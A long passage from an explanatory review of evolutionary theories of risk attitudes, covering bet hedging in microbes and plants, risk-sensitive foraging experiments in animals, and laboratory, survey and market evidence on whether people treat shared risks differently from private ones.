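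The experiment shows that random switching can evolve within a few rounds and then persist, but it doesn't test the trade-off between the two means. One colony of the new form was enough to start the next round, so a line lost nothing by producing many cells unsuited to current conditions. Beaumont and colleagues say that their design removed the disadvantage of hedging, and that without that design faster-growing types would have eliminated the switchers. The *carB* mutation also spread at first because it gave its carriers an ordinary competitive advantage over their immediate ancestor in still broth.

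### Recent candidates

Yeast may hedge in a similar way. When growing conditions suddenly worsen, some cells in a genetically identical population resume growth after a delay, while others stay arrested until conditions improve. George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, used a model to calculate that a mixture of both cell types maximises long-term fitness under a wide range of trade-offs between growth and delay. Their model makes hedging a plausible explanation, but a direct test would need to vary how often conditions worsen and check whether the share of arrested cells evolves to match.

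*Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* extends the seed-bank argument to a parasitic worm. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* compares fruit fly populations that evolved under predictable and random temperature changes. Flies from the predictable environments evolved longer lives in the heat, but the difference appeared only after researchers had raised all the flies in the same conditions. The paper suggests that effects passed from parents to offspring may have hidden the benefit, perhaps as a form of bet hedging. This explanation is a guess, because lifespans in the heat do not measure variance between generations.

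### Spreading offspring and avoiding risk

Biologists distinguish two kinds of bet hedging, as *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains. In diversifying bet hedging, a genotype produces varied individuals, so that no single event affects all of them alike. In conservative bet hedging, the genotype lowers the variance of each individual's fitness. An example would be taking the sure 3 offspring instead of the shared lottery. Dormant seeds, dormant spores and switching bacteria are examples of diversifying bet hedging, so these studies are relevant to whether a mixture has an advantage under shared risk. They don't test whether selection makes each individual avoid shared risks, which is the claim that matters most for human risk aversion.

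Seeds and bacteria have no preferences in the economist's sense. A plant can evolve the right germination fraction through the chemistry of its seeds, without estimating odds or telling a shared risk from a private one. A bad season can also stop an annual plant from reproducing at all, which rarely happens to a human family.

A genotype can hedge its bets while individuals that carry it seek risk. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) simulated both behaviors in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. Variable payoffs can benefit an individual, such as a hungry bird that expects to fall short of the food it needs. In their simulations, a preference for variable payoffs evolved in fine-grained environments, where individuals' fortunes are less closely correlated. An animal might therefore take risks to get its next meal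 even though its lineage hedges against bad years.

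## Choice experiments with animals

Since about 1980, researchers have studied animals' risk preferences by offering them a steady food source and a variable one with the same average yield. Many of these experiments test the energy budget rule, under which an animal should choose the variable source only if it expects to fall short of its food requirement. Because animals have to learn what each source yields by using it, experimenters often begin with forced trials, in which only one source is available, and then count how often the animal picks each source when both are available.

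### Early support for the rule

In 1980 Caraco, Martindale and Whittam gave yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds, a choice between a feeding station with a fixed number of millet seeds and one with a variable number. The birds preferred the fixed station when they were gaining enough energy to cover their daily needs and the variable one when they were not. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) reviewed 59 studies of this kind in *Risky Theories* and point out a flaw in the design. To hold a bird's intake at a set level, the experimenters made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. A variable number of seeds therefore also meant a variable wait, and the birds may have been responding to the waits.

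Caraco and colleagues removed this flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead. One station gave 4 seeds on every visit, and the other gave 1 or 7 with equal chance. At 1°C, when staying warm takes more energy, the birds chose the variable station 60 percent of the time on average. At 19°C they chose it 37 percent of the time.

Kacelnik and Bateson doubt that the birds knew the odds. Each bird made 40 visits a day for three days, and only eight of each day's forced visits were to the variable station. Many birds behaved much the same on all three days, which suggests they had settled on a preference after the first day's eight forced visits to that station. An animal would need about 96 visits to estimate an even chance to within ten percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If each visit is an independent draw, about one bird in seven would get 7 seeds at most twice in eight visits,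 and so average 2.5 seeds or fewer instead of 4. Such errors add noise but do not explain why the birds' preferences differed between the two temperatures.

Kacelnik and Bateson note that it is also unclear how much the switch would benefit a wild bird. A bird that made 500 visits a day, all to the variable station, would collect 2,000 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of only 67, or about 3 percent of the mean. Its choice of station could therefore affect its survival only if its expected intake was already close to its requirement.

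Barnard and Brown reported the predicted switch in common shrews in 1985. The shrews chose between fixed and variable numbers of mealworm pieces, and the experimenters changed the shrews' energy budgets by varying the time between trials. The result fits the rule, but the reasoning behind it suits shrews less well than birds, because it assumes that an animal can starve only at the end of the day, whereas a shrew can starve while foraging. In models where an animal must stay above a lethal level of reserves at all times and gains energy on average, it should always avoid risk. Adding interruptions, such as bad weather or a predator, can make risk-taking the better choice at intermediate reserves.

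Cartar and Dill (1990), in *Why are bumble bees risk-sensitive foragers?*, changed the food reserves of a whole colony rather than an individual. They either drained the colony's honey pots or added sugar solution to them, and tested nine workers from four colonies under both conditions. Each bee chose between two patches of artificial flowers. For most bees, every flower in the steady patch held 2 microlitres of solution, while half the flowers in the variable patch held 1 and half held 5. The bees flew to the variable patch first on 57 percent of trips when the honey pots were empty, compared with 31 percent when the pots had been topped up. Eight of the nine bees shifted in this direction and the ninth did not change. Cartar and Dill left out a tenth bee that always preferred the same patch.

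Cartar and Dill put more solution on average in the variable patch because a bee takes longer to empty a full flower, and they wanted both patches to give the same rate of energy gain. They calculated each patch's rate by averaging the rates for its individual flowers, because earlier experiments suggested that bees judge flowers this way. By the usual measure, total energy divided by total time, their timing data make the variable patch about 16 percent better, so an overall preference for it would not demonstrate a taste for risk. The shift in preference between conditions is better evidence, because the patches stayed the same while the honey pots changed.

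Cartar's 1991 follow-up used two species of wildflower, one more variable than the other. Bees from depleted colonies preferred the more variable species, and bees from well-stocked colonies had no preference. Honeybees in a 1994 experiment had no preference in either condition.

### How often the rule holds

Kacelnik and Bateson's review covers 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. In 24 of its 59 studies, the experimenters changed the animals' energy or water budgets. When the amount of food varied, 14 experiments found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspect that the true failure rate is higher, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. When the delay before food varied, no experiment found a convincing shift.

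The rule seemed to work better for small birds than for large ones, as one would expect if small birds carry few reserves and are more likely to starve overnight. But experimenters had studied variable delays only in larger birds, such as pigeons, jays and starlings, so the rule's failures could be due to either body size or the kind of variation.

Later reviews have been less favourable. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a 2013 count by Kacelnik and El Mouden that found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) reports that preferences depend on which quantity varies and how many options there are, as well as on the animal's energy state. Houston and Rosenström consider the older reviews out of date and call for a new one that covers all the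 experiments.

They also point out that most researchers average an animal's choices over a session, which discards the information needed for a sharper test. A hungry animal that gambles and loses is even further from its requirement, so under the rule it should gamble again. If it wins, it may have enough food to stop. Rats tend to do the opposite, usually returning to the variable option after a good outcome. Monkeys and people often stay after a win and leave after a loss. Kacelnik and Bateson had proposed this comparison in 1996, noting that an animal that learns only from its latest rewards should favour an option that has just given a large one.

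### Defending the theory after a failed test

The energy budget rule is only one of several models in which risk-taking serves survival or reproduction, so a failed test need not count against the others. For example, an animal may need one amount of food to survive and a larger amount to reproduce as well. Houston and Rosenström illustrate this with an animal for which survival is worth 5 units of future reproduction, and survival plus immediate reproduction is worth 7. Suppose that it needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to do both, and that every option gives 12 on average:

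| Food option | Possible outcomes | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12 | 5 |
| Moderately variable | 10 or 14 | 6 |
| Highly variable | 7 or 17 | 3.5 |

The best choice is the moderately variable option, because it gives the animal a chance to reproduce without any risk of starving. Rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate level of variability in a 1999 experiment. Taking a risk to reproduce today becomes more attractive if a predator may kill the animal before tomorrow.

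These models are more realistic than the original rule, but they make the theory hard to refute. Kacelnik and Bateson observe that a researcher can always say an experiment tested the wrong model, and that nobody knows enough about most species to choose the right one in advance. They conclude that this flexibility reduces the theory's value as an explanation.

Explanations of differences between species have the same problem. In a 2008 experiment, chimpanzees preferred a variable option more than bonobos did, and the researchers suggested that chimpanzees take more risks because their food in the wild is less certain. Another group argued that lemurs should avoid risk because they evolved in Madagascar's unpredictable environment, and the lemurs did avoid it. An uncertain environment cannot explain both results without a further reason why it would favour opposite attitudes to risk. Houston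 and Rosenström expect such an environment to favour ways of coping with uncertainty, such as storing food, rather than a liking for variable rewards.

Preferences also vary within species. Breeding Siberian jays preferred the more variable option, while unrelated subordinate birds preferred the less variable one. Rhesus macaques have often sought risk in the laboratory but avoided it when foraging in a large enclosure. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence of a species' inherited attitude to risk.

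### Pea plants

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh found the predicted switch in pea plants, which have no brain (*Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, 2016). They split the roots of each plant between two pots with the same average nutrient supply, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low and more in the constant pot when it was high.

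Dener and colleagues measured how plants performed at various constant nutrient levels and found an S-shaped curve. A plant whose success follows this curve should prefer variation when nutrients are scarce and avoid it when they are plentiful, as with the survival curve in McDermott's model.

Houston and Rosenström reject the argument because a plant's success does not depend only on the total it receives. A bird that finds 6 seeds and then 2 ends the day with the same reserves as one that finds 2 and then 6, but a plant that has rich soil early grows more roots, which changes how much it can use later. A curve measured under constant conditions therefore doesn't show how a plant performs when conditions vary over its life.

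The plants may also have switched without responding to risk itself. Suppose root growth in a pot rises with the square of the nutrient level when nutrients are scarce. A constant level of 2 then produces 4 units of growth, while alternating between 1 and 3 produces an average of 5. If growth levels off when nutrients are plentiful, the constant pot produces more. Dener and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not have evolved as a response to variation. The experiment does show that a result in line with the rule can arise without anything like weighing the chance of starvation.

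### Judging amounts and delays in proportion

The main rival to the energy budget rule is Reboreda and Kacelnik's 1991 theory of imprecise memory, which predicts that animals avoid variable amounts and prefer variable delays regardless of their energy reserves. In the usual version, an animal's memory of an amount has a normal distribution around the true value, with a standard deviation proportional to that value. If a station gives 1 or 7 seeds, the animal's memory of it is a mixture of two distributions, a narrow one around 1 and a wide one around 7. The animal recalls one value from this mixture when it compares stations.

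One estimate from starlings puts the standard deviation of a remembered amount at 40 percent of the amount. With that figure, the theory predicts that a bird in the junco experiment would choose the variable station over a steady 4 seeds 43 percent of the time. It would choose a delay of 5 or 15 seconds over a steady 10 seconds 56 percent of the time. The preferences are opposite because the same lopsided memory makes the variable amount seem smaller and the variable delay seem shorter in more than half of comparisons, and birds prefer more food but shorter delays.

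Other experiments support the assumption about memory. In one study, starlings fed from a patch that delivered food at regular intervals until it ran out without warning. The time they waited before giving up was proportional to the interval, and so was the variation in that time. In another study, starlings chose between a fixed amount of food and one that the experimenters adjusted, and their choices became less precise as the amounts grew.

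The most consistent finding in Kacelnik and Bateson's review is that animals usually avoid variable amounts or are indifferent to them, but almost always prefer variable delays. Three studies compared both kinds of variation in the same species, either rats or starlings, and all found this difference. The energy budget rule gives no general reason for it.

However, the theory does not explain why reserves matter. Published estimates of memory's imprecision range from 16 to 60 percent. For any value in this range, the model predicts that juncos choose the variable station 42 to 50 percent of the time at either temperature, but at 1°C they chose it 60 percent of the time. Hunger might make memory less exact, but that would change the strength of the preference without reversing it.

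Some later findings count against the theory more generally. It always predicts risk aversion when an animal chooses between a steady amount and two equally likely amounts with the same mean. Houston and Rosenström list experiments that found risk-seeking in this situation in pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchin monkeys, macaques, Siberian jays and people. The theory also predicts too many errors. Suppose one option has a delay of 4 or 12 seconds and another a delay of 8 or 24. Even with perfect memory, an animal that recalls one delay for each option will compare 12 with 8 a quarter of the time and choose the option that is slower on average. In a similar experiment, pigeons rarely made this mistake.

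A third account, based on learning, fits the data on delays better. Animals associate a signal with food more strongly when the food arrives sooner after it. If the effect of each reward is inversely proportional to its delay, rewards after 5 and 15 seconds are together as effective as two rewards after 7.5 seconds, the harmonic mean of the delays. The memory theory predicts indifference at the geometric mean, 8.7 seconds. In experiments, pigeons and starlings were indifferent at a delay close to the harmonic mean.

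Associative learning also explains why a delay between choosing and eating affects an animal's preference much more than an equally long delay after the meal, even though both take the same time away from foraging. This difference is probably a side effect of learning that is good at linking causes to their effects, rather than an adaptation to risk. Kacelnik and Bateson note that choosing this way can reduce the amount of food animals gather, and that starlings on natural pastures would lose a significant amount of energy as a result. But associative learning explains much less about how animals respond to variable amounts of food. Houston and Rosenström conclude that no simple general account, whether based on survival or on mental mechanisms, explains the evidence as a whole.

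### Loss aversion in capuchins

Waiting times are also central to a dispute about whether monkeys share people's dislike of losses. In 2006 Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos reported experiments in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for pieces of apple. One trader first showed a monkey one piece and the other showed two, but both then gave it either one or two pieces with equal chance. The monkeys could expect 1.5 pieces from either trader, but they preferred the trader who showed one piece. In another test, both traders always gave one piece, but one first showed two, and the monkeys preferred the other.

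Chen and colleagues interpreted this as loss aversion. If the monkeys took the number of pieces on display as their reference point, a second piece from one trader would feel like a gain, and a missing piece from the other would feel like a loss. Since capuchins and people share an ancestor, the result would suggest that loss aversion is older than human markets and culture.

Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2008 that the traders differed in how long they made the monkeys wait. A trader who shows two pieces and gives one has to remove a piece first, which delays the food. Silberberg and colleagues' own experiments with monkeys and people were consistent with this explanation.

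The reply is persuasive because delays before food strongly affect animals' choices. It applies most clearly when both traders always gave one piece, since only one of them had to take a piece away. It applies less clearly when the outcome varied, because the trader who showed one piece sometimes had to add another. A better test would make both traders take the same time to hand over the food, whatever they had shown.

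A similar question arises with starlings. In 2002 Marsh and Kacelnik compared the birds' responses to unexpectedly good and bad food rewards with people's responses to gains and losses. Houston and Rosenström think the results can be explained without that comparison. So far, neither species provides firm evidence that loss aversion is an inherited trait shared with people.

### Shared and separate luck

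Almost none of these experiments varied whether the animals all got the same random outcome or each got its own. Each junco and shrew drew its own rewards, and Cartar and Dill let only one bee out of the colony at a time. The results therefore do not test whether selection made animals more cautious about aggregate risk than about idiosyncratic risk.

For the bumblebees, the distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk might matter even for a single meal. Workers bring nectar to a common store, so a colony's reserves depend on the combined luck of all its foragers. Suppose the workers make 1,000 visits to flowers that hold 1 or 5 microlitres with equal chance. If the flowers' contents are independent, the colony collects about 3,000 microlitres, with a standard deviation of 63. If all the flowers hold 1 on some days and 5 on others, perhaps because of the weather, it collects 1,000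 or 5,000. A colony that needed 3,500 to avoid starvation would almost never collect enough in the first case but would do so half the time in the second.

Gambling on separate flowers would therefore do little for a hungry colony in the wild, but Cartar and Dill's bees did it. They may follow a simple rule that evolved for variation shared by many flowers, such as good and bad days for a whole plant species.

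An experimenter could test this by offering bees two kinds of variable patch. In one, the flowers would vary independently, and in the other they would all be rich or all be poor on a given day. If the bees' response to shared variation evolved because it helped colonies survive, workers from colonies with depleted stores should prefer the patch with shared variation, and workers from well-stocked colonies should avoid it. To test the prediction about selection across generations, a researcher would also have to compare risks that strike one colony with risks that strike every colony in the population.

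## Experiments, surveys and market data on people

Unlike the animal experiments, economists' experiments on people have compared a gamble whose outcome everyone in the room shares with the same gamble played separately by each person. If selection made people more cautious about aggregate risk than about idiosyncratic risk, participants should gamble less when they all win or lose together. They do in some experiments, but they gamble more in others.

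### Shared and separate luck in the laboratory

The main evidence for the prediction is a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino, which Robson and Robalino describe. Each participant chooses how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fires at a random height. The participant earns a fixed amount per box if the laser misses the stack and nothing if it hits. Taller stacks are therefore riskier, and a risk-neutral person stacks 25 boxes.

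Every participant did this task alone and in one of three group versions. In the first, the participant's choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser determined the outcome for all 31. In the second, participants chose only for themselves, but saw the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser. The third version was the same as the second, except that the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that hit the others would probably miss it. A given number of boxes always carried the same odds, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would make the same choice whether alone or in a group.

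Participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average when alone, and significantly fewer in both versions where everyone shared the same luck. With the hanging stack, they took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not significant. Discomfort about gambling with other people's money could explain the caution only where participants chose for the whole group. Imitation is also an unlikely explanation, because participants saw the other stacks in the hanging version too, yet were no more cautious there than when alone.

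The effect seems very small, however. If utility is earnings raised to the power r, relative risk aversion is 1 − r. Robson and Robalino report that r was 0.738 when participants chose on their own and fell by 0.0118 when they chose for the group, so relative risk aversion rose from about 0.26 to 0.27. If that figure is right, the change amounts to about a fifth of a box. In the simplest evolutionary model, with separate generations, relative risk aversion would rise to 1 for a fully shared risk.

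Strictly, the theory predicts no effect in this setting, because the shared luck of 31 people hardly matters to a large population. Robson and Robalino suggest that selection may have produced a rule of thumb that people also apply to small groups. This is possible, but then a null result would not have counted against the theory either.

An insurance experiment that Friedl ran with Katharina Lima de Miranda and Ulrich Schmidt, reported in *Decision Making in Social Contexts* (Friedl, 2017), gave the opposite result. They gave 149 students in Kiel 10 euros each, with a 50 percent chance of losing it all. The students could insure the whole amount, and marked which of ten prices, from 4 to 6.25 euros, they would pay. In four groups each student's loss was separate, and in four others one draw decided whether the whole group lost. On average, students would pay 5.35 euros to insure against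 a separate loss and 5.04 euros against a shared one. At the fair price of 5 euros, 73 percent insured against the separate loss and 56 percent against the shared one.

For someone who considers only the 10 euros, those average prices imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.10 for the separate loss and 0.01 for the shared one. This difference is several times larger than in the box experiment and is in the opposite direction.

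Friedl explains this by inequality aversion, a dislike of having less than others and, to a smaller degree, of having more. Suppose a student counts each euro of falling behind a classmate as a loss of 50 cents and each euro of being ahead as a loss of 25 cents, and expects the classmate to stay uninsured. If the loss is shared, staying uninsured keeps the two students equal. Buying insurance for 5 euros puts the student 5 euros behind half the time and 5 euros ahead otherwise, which the student counts as an average loss of 1.88 euros. If the losses are separate, the average loss from inequality is 1.88 euros with or without insurance. The student should therefore avoid insurance against the shared loss and be indifferent about insuring against the separate one.

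Robson and Robalino use a 1980 result that helps connect the two accounts. A person dislikes sharing luck with others if they value an extra euro less when the others have more. Selection in Robson's model favours this attitude, since a child is a smaller share of the next generation when everyone else has many children. Someone who hates falling behind values an extra euro more when others are rich, and so likes sharing luck. Both motives could exist in the same person, and an experiment measures only their combined effect.

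Friedl also cites a 2011 experiment as evidence that people prefer independent risks, but it does not support the evolutionary prediction. In it, 121 students at a Dutch university chose how ten other people would be paid. In one question, they could give each of the ten a separate 30 percent chance of getting 20 euros instead of 10, or have exactly three of the ten, picked at random, get 20 euros and the rest 10. In the three questions of this type, 68 to 83 percent of students chose the separate lotteries. But a dislike of aggregate risk would favour the fixed allocation, which always pays the group 130 euros in total, while the separate lotteries could pay anything from 100 to 200. The students may not have wanted to decide that some people would lose.

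When the same students chose lotteries for themselves, the others' lotteries made little difference. The only significant difference between shared and separate luck was that students gambled more often when the others would receive the same payoff. Children also seemed to like equality in an experiment by Kroll and Davidovitz. When 211 eight-year-olds chose between alternatives with the same individual risk, most picked the one with more equal outcomes. The 107 children from kibbutzim did not differ significantly from the 104 from a city.

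How experimenters present payoffs may explain some of the disagreement. Gaudeul (2015), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, points out that experiments usually show a participant's payoff next to the other person's, which draws attention to inequality. The box experiment deserves the most weight because it is the only one of these that varied the direction of the correlation while letting each participant choose for themselves. But it found a small effect, and the others suggest that a dislike of inequality can easily outweigh it.

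### Guessing a biased sequence

The evolutionary theory also predicts when probability matching should occur, which allows a different test. Researchers have observed matching in thousands of people and in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. Andrew Lo, Katherine Marlowe and Ruixun Zhang describe their study, *To maximize or randomize?*, as the first experimental test of Brennan and Lo's model. They recruited 82 volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who guessed 200 times whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70 percent of the time, and the volunteers had to discover this for themselves.

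A right guess earned 2 virtual dollars, and a wrong one earned nothing for some volunteers and 1 virtual dollar for others. The model favours matching only when a wrong guess earns nothing. Each virtual dollar was worth 5 cents, and volunteers also received $5 for taking part.

| Way of guessing | Expected right guesses out of 200 | Pay if a wrong guess earns 0 | Pay if a wrong guess earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
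| Always the likelier picture | 140 | $19.00 | $22.00 |
| Exact matching | 116 | $16.60 | $20.80 |

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang excluded seven volunteers who kept choosing a picture that could not pay in a simpler control game. They also excluded everyone's first 50 guesses, when the volunteers were still learning which picture was more common. In the remaining guesses, the volunteers who earned nothing for a mistake chose the more common picture less often than the others, as the model predicts. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test that accounts for correlation among each person's guesses (p = 0.022).

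The difference was far smaller than predicted, though. The model predicts that one group will choose the likelier picture 70 percent of the time and the other will always choose it, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the reported test statistic implies a gap of five or six points. The median volunteer guessed right 129 times, which corresponds to choosing the likelier picture about 86 percent of the time, roughly halfway between the two predictions. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang say the model fit poorly because a game worth about $20 has little to do with anyone's reproductive success.

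Their result counts against the idea that people match because too little is at stake. Matching cost $2.40 over the game when a wrong guess earned nothing, but only $1.20 when it earned 1 virtual dollar. If people matched because mistakes cost little, those who earned something for a wrong guess should have matched more, but they matched less. With practice, volunteers chose the likelier picture more often after the first 50 guesses, but their behaviour stayed fairly stable over the other 150, even though they saw the result every time.

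Many volunteers seem to have been looking for patterns in a random sequence. About 44 percent said they had found one, and they matched more than the others did. In the fitted model, someone who would otherwise choose the likelier picture 86 percent of the time chooses it 78 percent of the time if they reported a pattern, and 82 percent if they had taken a class in probability or statistics. The effect of the class surprised Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, who suggest that these volunteers were trying to beat the game. Volunteers with children also matched more, but there were only nine of them among the 75.

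If people chose at random as in Brennan and Lo's model, each guess would be independent of the ones before it, but for about half of the volunteers it was not. One volunteer picked Pitt most of the time but switched to Jolie if he had appeared at least six times in a row. The payoff for a wrong guess affected only the volunteers who said they had a strategy, although few said they had none. This fits the pattern-seeking account better than an inherited tendency to randomise. A larger gap in payoff between right and wrong guesses could make people search harder for a pattern, which would produce the same difference between groups.

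A later experiment tested whether people mix their bets because they mistakenly think this hedges them. Someone who bets on Jolie in some rounds and on Pitt in others may feel partly insured because one of the two bets always wins, even though they hold only one bet in each round. In *Does correlation matter in probability matching*, Zhou (2024) varied the correlation between the options' outcomes. This should affect choices if people think they are hedging, but not if they mix because of errors or a taste for variety. Zhou concludes that the vast majority randomised deliberately because they misperceived an opportunity to hedge.

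In the evolutionary model, a type hedges because its members hold different bets on the same event. People in Zhou's experiment behaved as if one person could get the same benefit by switching between rounds. Selection could have given people a general liking for hedges that they misapply, just as Lo, Marlowe and Zhang argue that people misapply preferences formed under shared risk. But people also learn that spreading bets is sensible from ordinary investments, where they can hold several at once. Zhou's result helps explain what people think they are doing, and is compatible with either an evolved or a learned liking for hedges.

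### Need, rank and the choices of others

The energy budget rule predicts that people gamble when a safe choice would leave them short. An experimenter could test it by paying volunteers only if their total earnings reach a target. Someone who has 90 points, needs 100 and has one choice left should prefer an even chance of 10 points or none to a sure 5. Most people would probably choose the gamble, but this would show that they understood the payment scheme rather than that they had inherited the energy budget rule.

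According to an influential theory in psychology, people who grew up poor respond to life-threatening situations by taking more financial risks. *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study suggesting that this link may be much weaker than researchers thought. The energy budget rule depends on whether a person will meet their current needs, so a weak effect of childhood poverty would not refute it.

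Evidence about rank is also mixed. In a 2012 experiment that Friedl describes, participants chose between lotteries while another person received a fixed payment. They were more cautious when they could at best match the other person than when they were certain to earn at least as much. In models of competition for rank, by contrast, people who are behind should tend to gamble more. But falling behind had no consequences in this experiment, whereas in those models people who fall behind lose a place or a mate.

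Rank models usually predict stronger effects in men, because men's reproductive success varies more. In a regression on data from Friedl's insurance experiment, the difference between separate and shared losses was about 67 cents for men and 11 cents for women. He and his colleagues found a similar difference between the sexes when participants did not know the odds. This fits the idea that men pay more attention to their position relative to others. The men were less cautious about a shared loss, not simply more willing to take risks.

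Friedl also compared Germany with a small-scale society in Papua New Guinea. In Germany, men and women differed in how they took risks when others were involved, which he attributes mainly to women taking less risk to avoid differences between themselves and the other players. He and his colleagues detected no such difference between the sexes in Papua New Guinea. If men everywhere had inherited a stronger taste for social risk, it should have appeared there too, unless the sample was too small to reveal it.

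Other people's choices may also influence how much risk people take. Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann (2026), in *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion*, studied how people change the risks they will accept after learning about others' risky choices, and built an evolutionary model to predict these changes. If people adjust to each other in this way, lasting differences in risk taking could arise between groups with the same inherited attitudes.

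### Differences between individuals

Heller and Nehama's theory predicts that relative risk aversion toward aggregate risk ranges from 0 to 2, and that the differences are not genetic. Twin studies are relevant to the second prediction because they can estimate the genetic share of the variation. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations estimates the genetic share. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins implies a genetic share of 20 percent.

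Stern attributes 20 percent of the variation in risk-taking in experimental lotteries to genes, and 35 to 54 percent of the variation in compulsive gambling. Single lottery choices are noisy measures of a person's attitude. If half of the variation in them were noise, genes would account for 40 percent of the lasting differences between people. Genetic differences of this size contradict the strict version of the prediction, although most of the variation in the lottery experiments is not genetic. The twin studies also measured attitudes to private gambles, where the theory predicts that everyone is risk neutral.

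A genetic influence on risk-taking isn't evidence that selection favoured it. Strong selection tends to remove genetic variation because less successful variants disappear. Stern points out that genes influencing risk-taking may have spread because of their other effects on the nervous system. He also mentions studies linking risk-taking to variants of three genes involved in processing chemical signals in the brain. Results of this kind from small samples have often failed to replicate.

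The predicted range for relative risk aversion, from 0 to 2, is hard to test. In Friedl's insurance experiment, 35 percent of students would not pay the fair price, which implies a relative risk aversion below 0. The share was 27 percent among students who faced separate losses and 44 percent among those who faced a shared loss. Heller and Nehama would expect the opposite pattern, with everyone willing to pay the fair price to insure against separate losses and most people willing to pay more than that for shared ones.

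But the stakes were tiny compared with people's wealth. Someone with 10,000 euros and a relative risk aversion of 2 should pay only about a quarter of a cent more than the fair price to avoid an even chance of losing 10 euros. People who offer 50 cents more must be judging the gamble in isolation or reacting to something other than its effect on their wealth. Small laboratory gambles therefore provide little evidence about whether people have the attitudes to large losses that selection should have produced.

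A similar doubt applies to loss aversion and probability weighting. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value guaranteed payments described in the same piecemeal form as a lottery. For instance, instead of a 10 percent chance of $25, someone might get a tenth of $25, or $2.50 for certain. Participants distorted the values of these payments in much the same way as those of lotteries, often just as strongly. People who made larger errors with the guaranteed payments also made larger errors with lotteries.

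If people overvalue a certain $2.50 when it looks like a small chance of a large prize, a special attitude to risk can't be the cause. This result seriously challenges models that derive these patterns from survival thresholds or rare disasters. It fits better with models of a brain with limited precision, since a person who finds it hard to combine several numbers can make the same mistake whether or not chance is involved. The objection is weaker against the box experiment. Working out the odds there is equally hard with a shared or a private laser, so the difficulty should not produce a difference between the two, unless the sight of 30 other stacks is distracting.

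### Shares and insurance

Shares are a natural place to look for an aversion to aggregate risk, because a crash hurts most investors at once. People invest far less in the stock market than their aversion to other risks implies, which economists call the equity premium puzzle. Robson and Orr (2021) argue in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* that an evolved aversion to aggregate risk may help explain this puzzle.

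A standard approximation shows roughly how large the puzzle is. An investor should put into shares a fraction of wealth equal to the expected extra return on shares over safe assets, divided by the product of relative risk aversion and the variance of the return on shares. If shares yield 6 percentage points more per year than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 20 points, this fraction is 1.5 divided by relative risk aversion. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 would hold 30 percent of their wealth in shares, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 would hold 75 percent.

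In the simplest model, with separate generations, selection favours a relative risk aversion of 1 towards shared risks. This is higher than for private risks, which would lead people to hold fewer shares. But with these returns, an investor with a risk aversion of 1 would still borrow to put 150 percent of their wealth into shares. To explain low shareholdings, people would need a stronger aversion to shared risks, which selection could favour if, for example, those below some level of consumption had no children.

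Raising risk aversion creates another problem. In the standard model, a single number describes both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike changes in consumption over time. If we ignore uncertainty, someone with a relative risk aversion of 10 and consumption growing 2 percent a year would want to borrow against this growth unless the interest rate were above 20 percent. Robson and Orr therefore also use a dynamic model, and report that selection favours investors who would hold fewer shares while still making reasonable trade-offs over time.

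Economists have also explained the puzzle without evolution. Robson and Robalino mention a 1999 model by John Campbell and John Cochrane, in which people judge their consumption against the level they are used to. Suppose someone is used to consuming 90 units, now consumes 100, and has logarithmic utility from the extra 10. A 1 percent fall in consumption then takes away a tenth of the extra, so their relative risk aversion is 10 and they would hold only 15 percent of their wealth in shares. Other explanations are that investors fear rare crashes, or that they check their returns often and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Low shareholdings fit all of these explanations, so they aren't specific evidence for an evolved dislike of shared risk.

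Ordinary investors may not pay attention to correlation. Kallir and Sonsino (2009), in *The Neglect of Correlation in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to divide money between two assets and varied the correlation between the returns. The correlation did not significantly affect their allocations, although their predictions of future returns changed drastically when it became negative. These predictions tended to reproduce the historical distribution of returns, which is a form of probability matching. People who neglect the correlation between their own assets may also not notice how closely their outcomes are correlated with other people's.

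Insurance is a clearer problem for the evolutionary prediction. A flood hits a whole neighbourhood, so people should be especially keen to insure against it. But Friedl notes that few Americans buy flood insurance, even though the government subsidises it. Many people do pay a lot to insure against small private losses. He cites a 2010 analysis of 50,000 home insurance policies, in which most homeowners paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. About 5 percent of policyholders made a claim each year, so the extra cover was worth $25 a year on average. This behaviour doesn't fit Sinn's suggestion that people are fairly risk neutral about individual losses.

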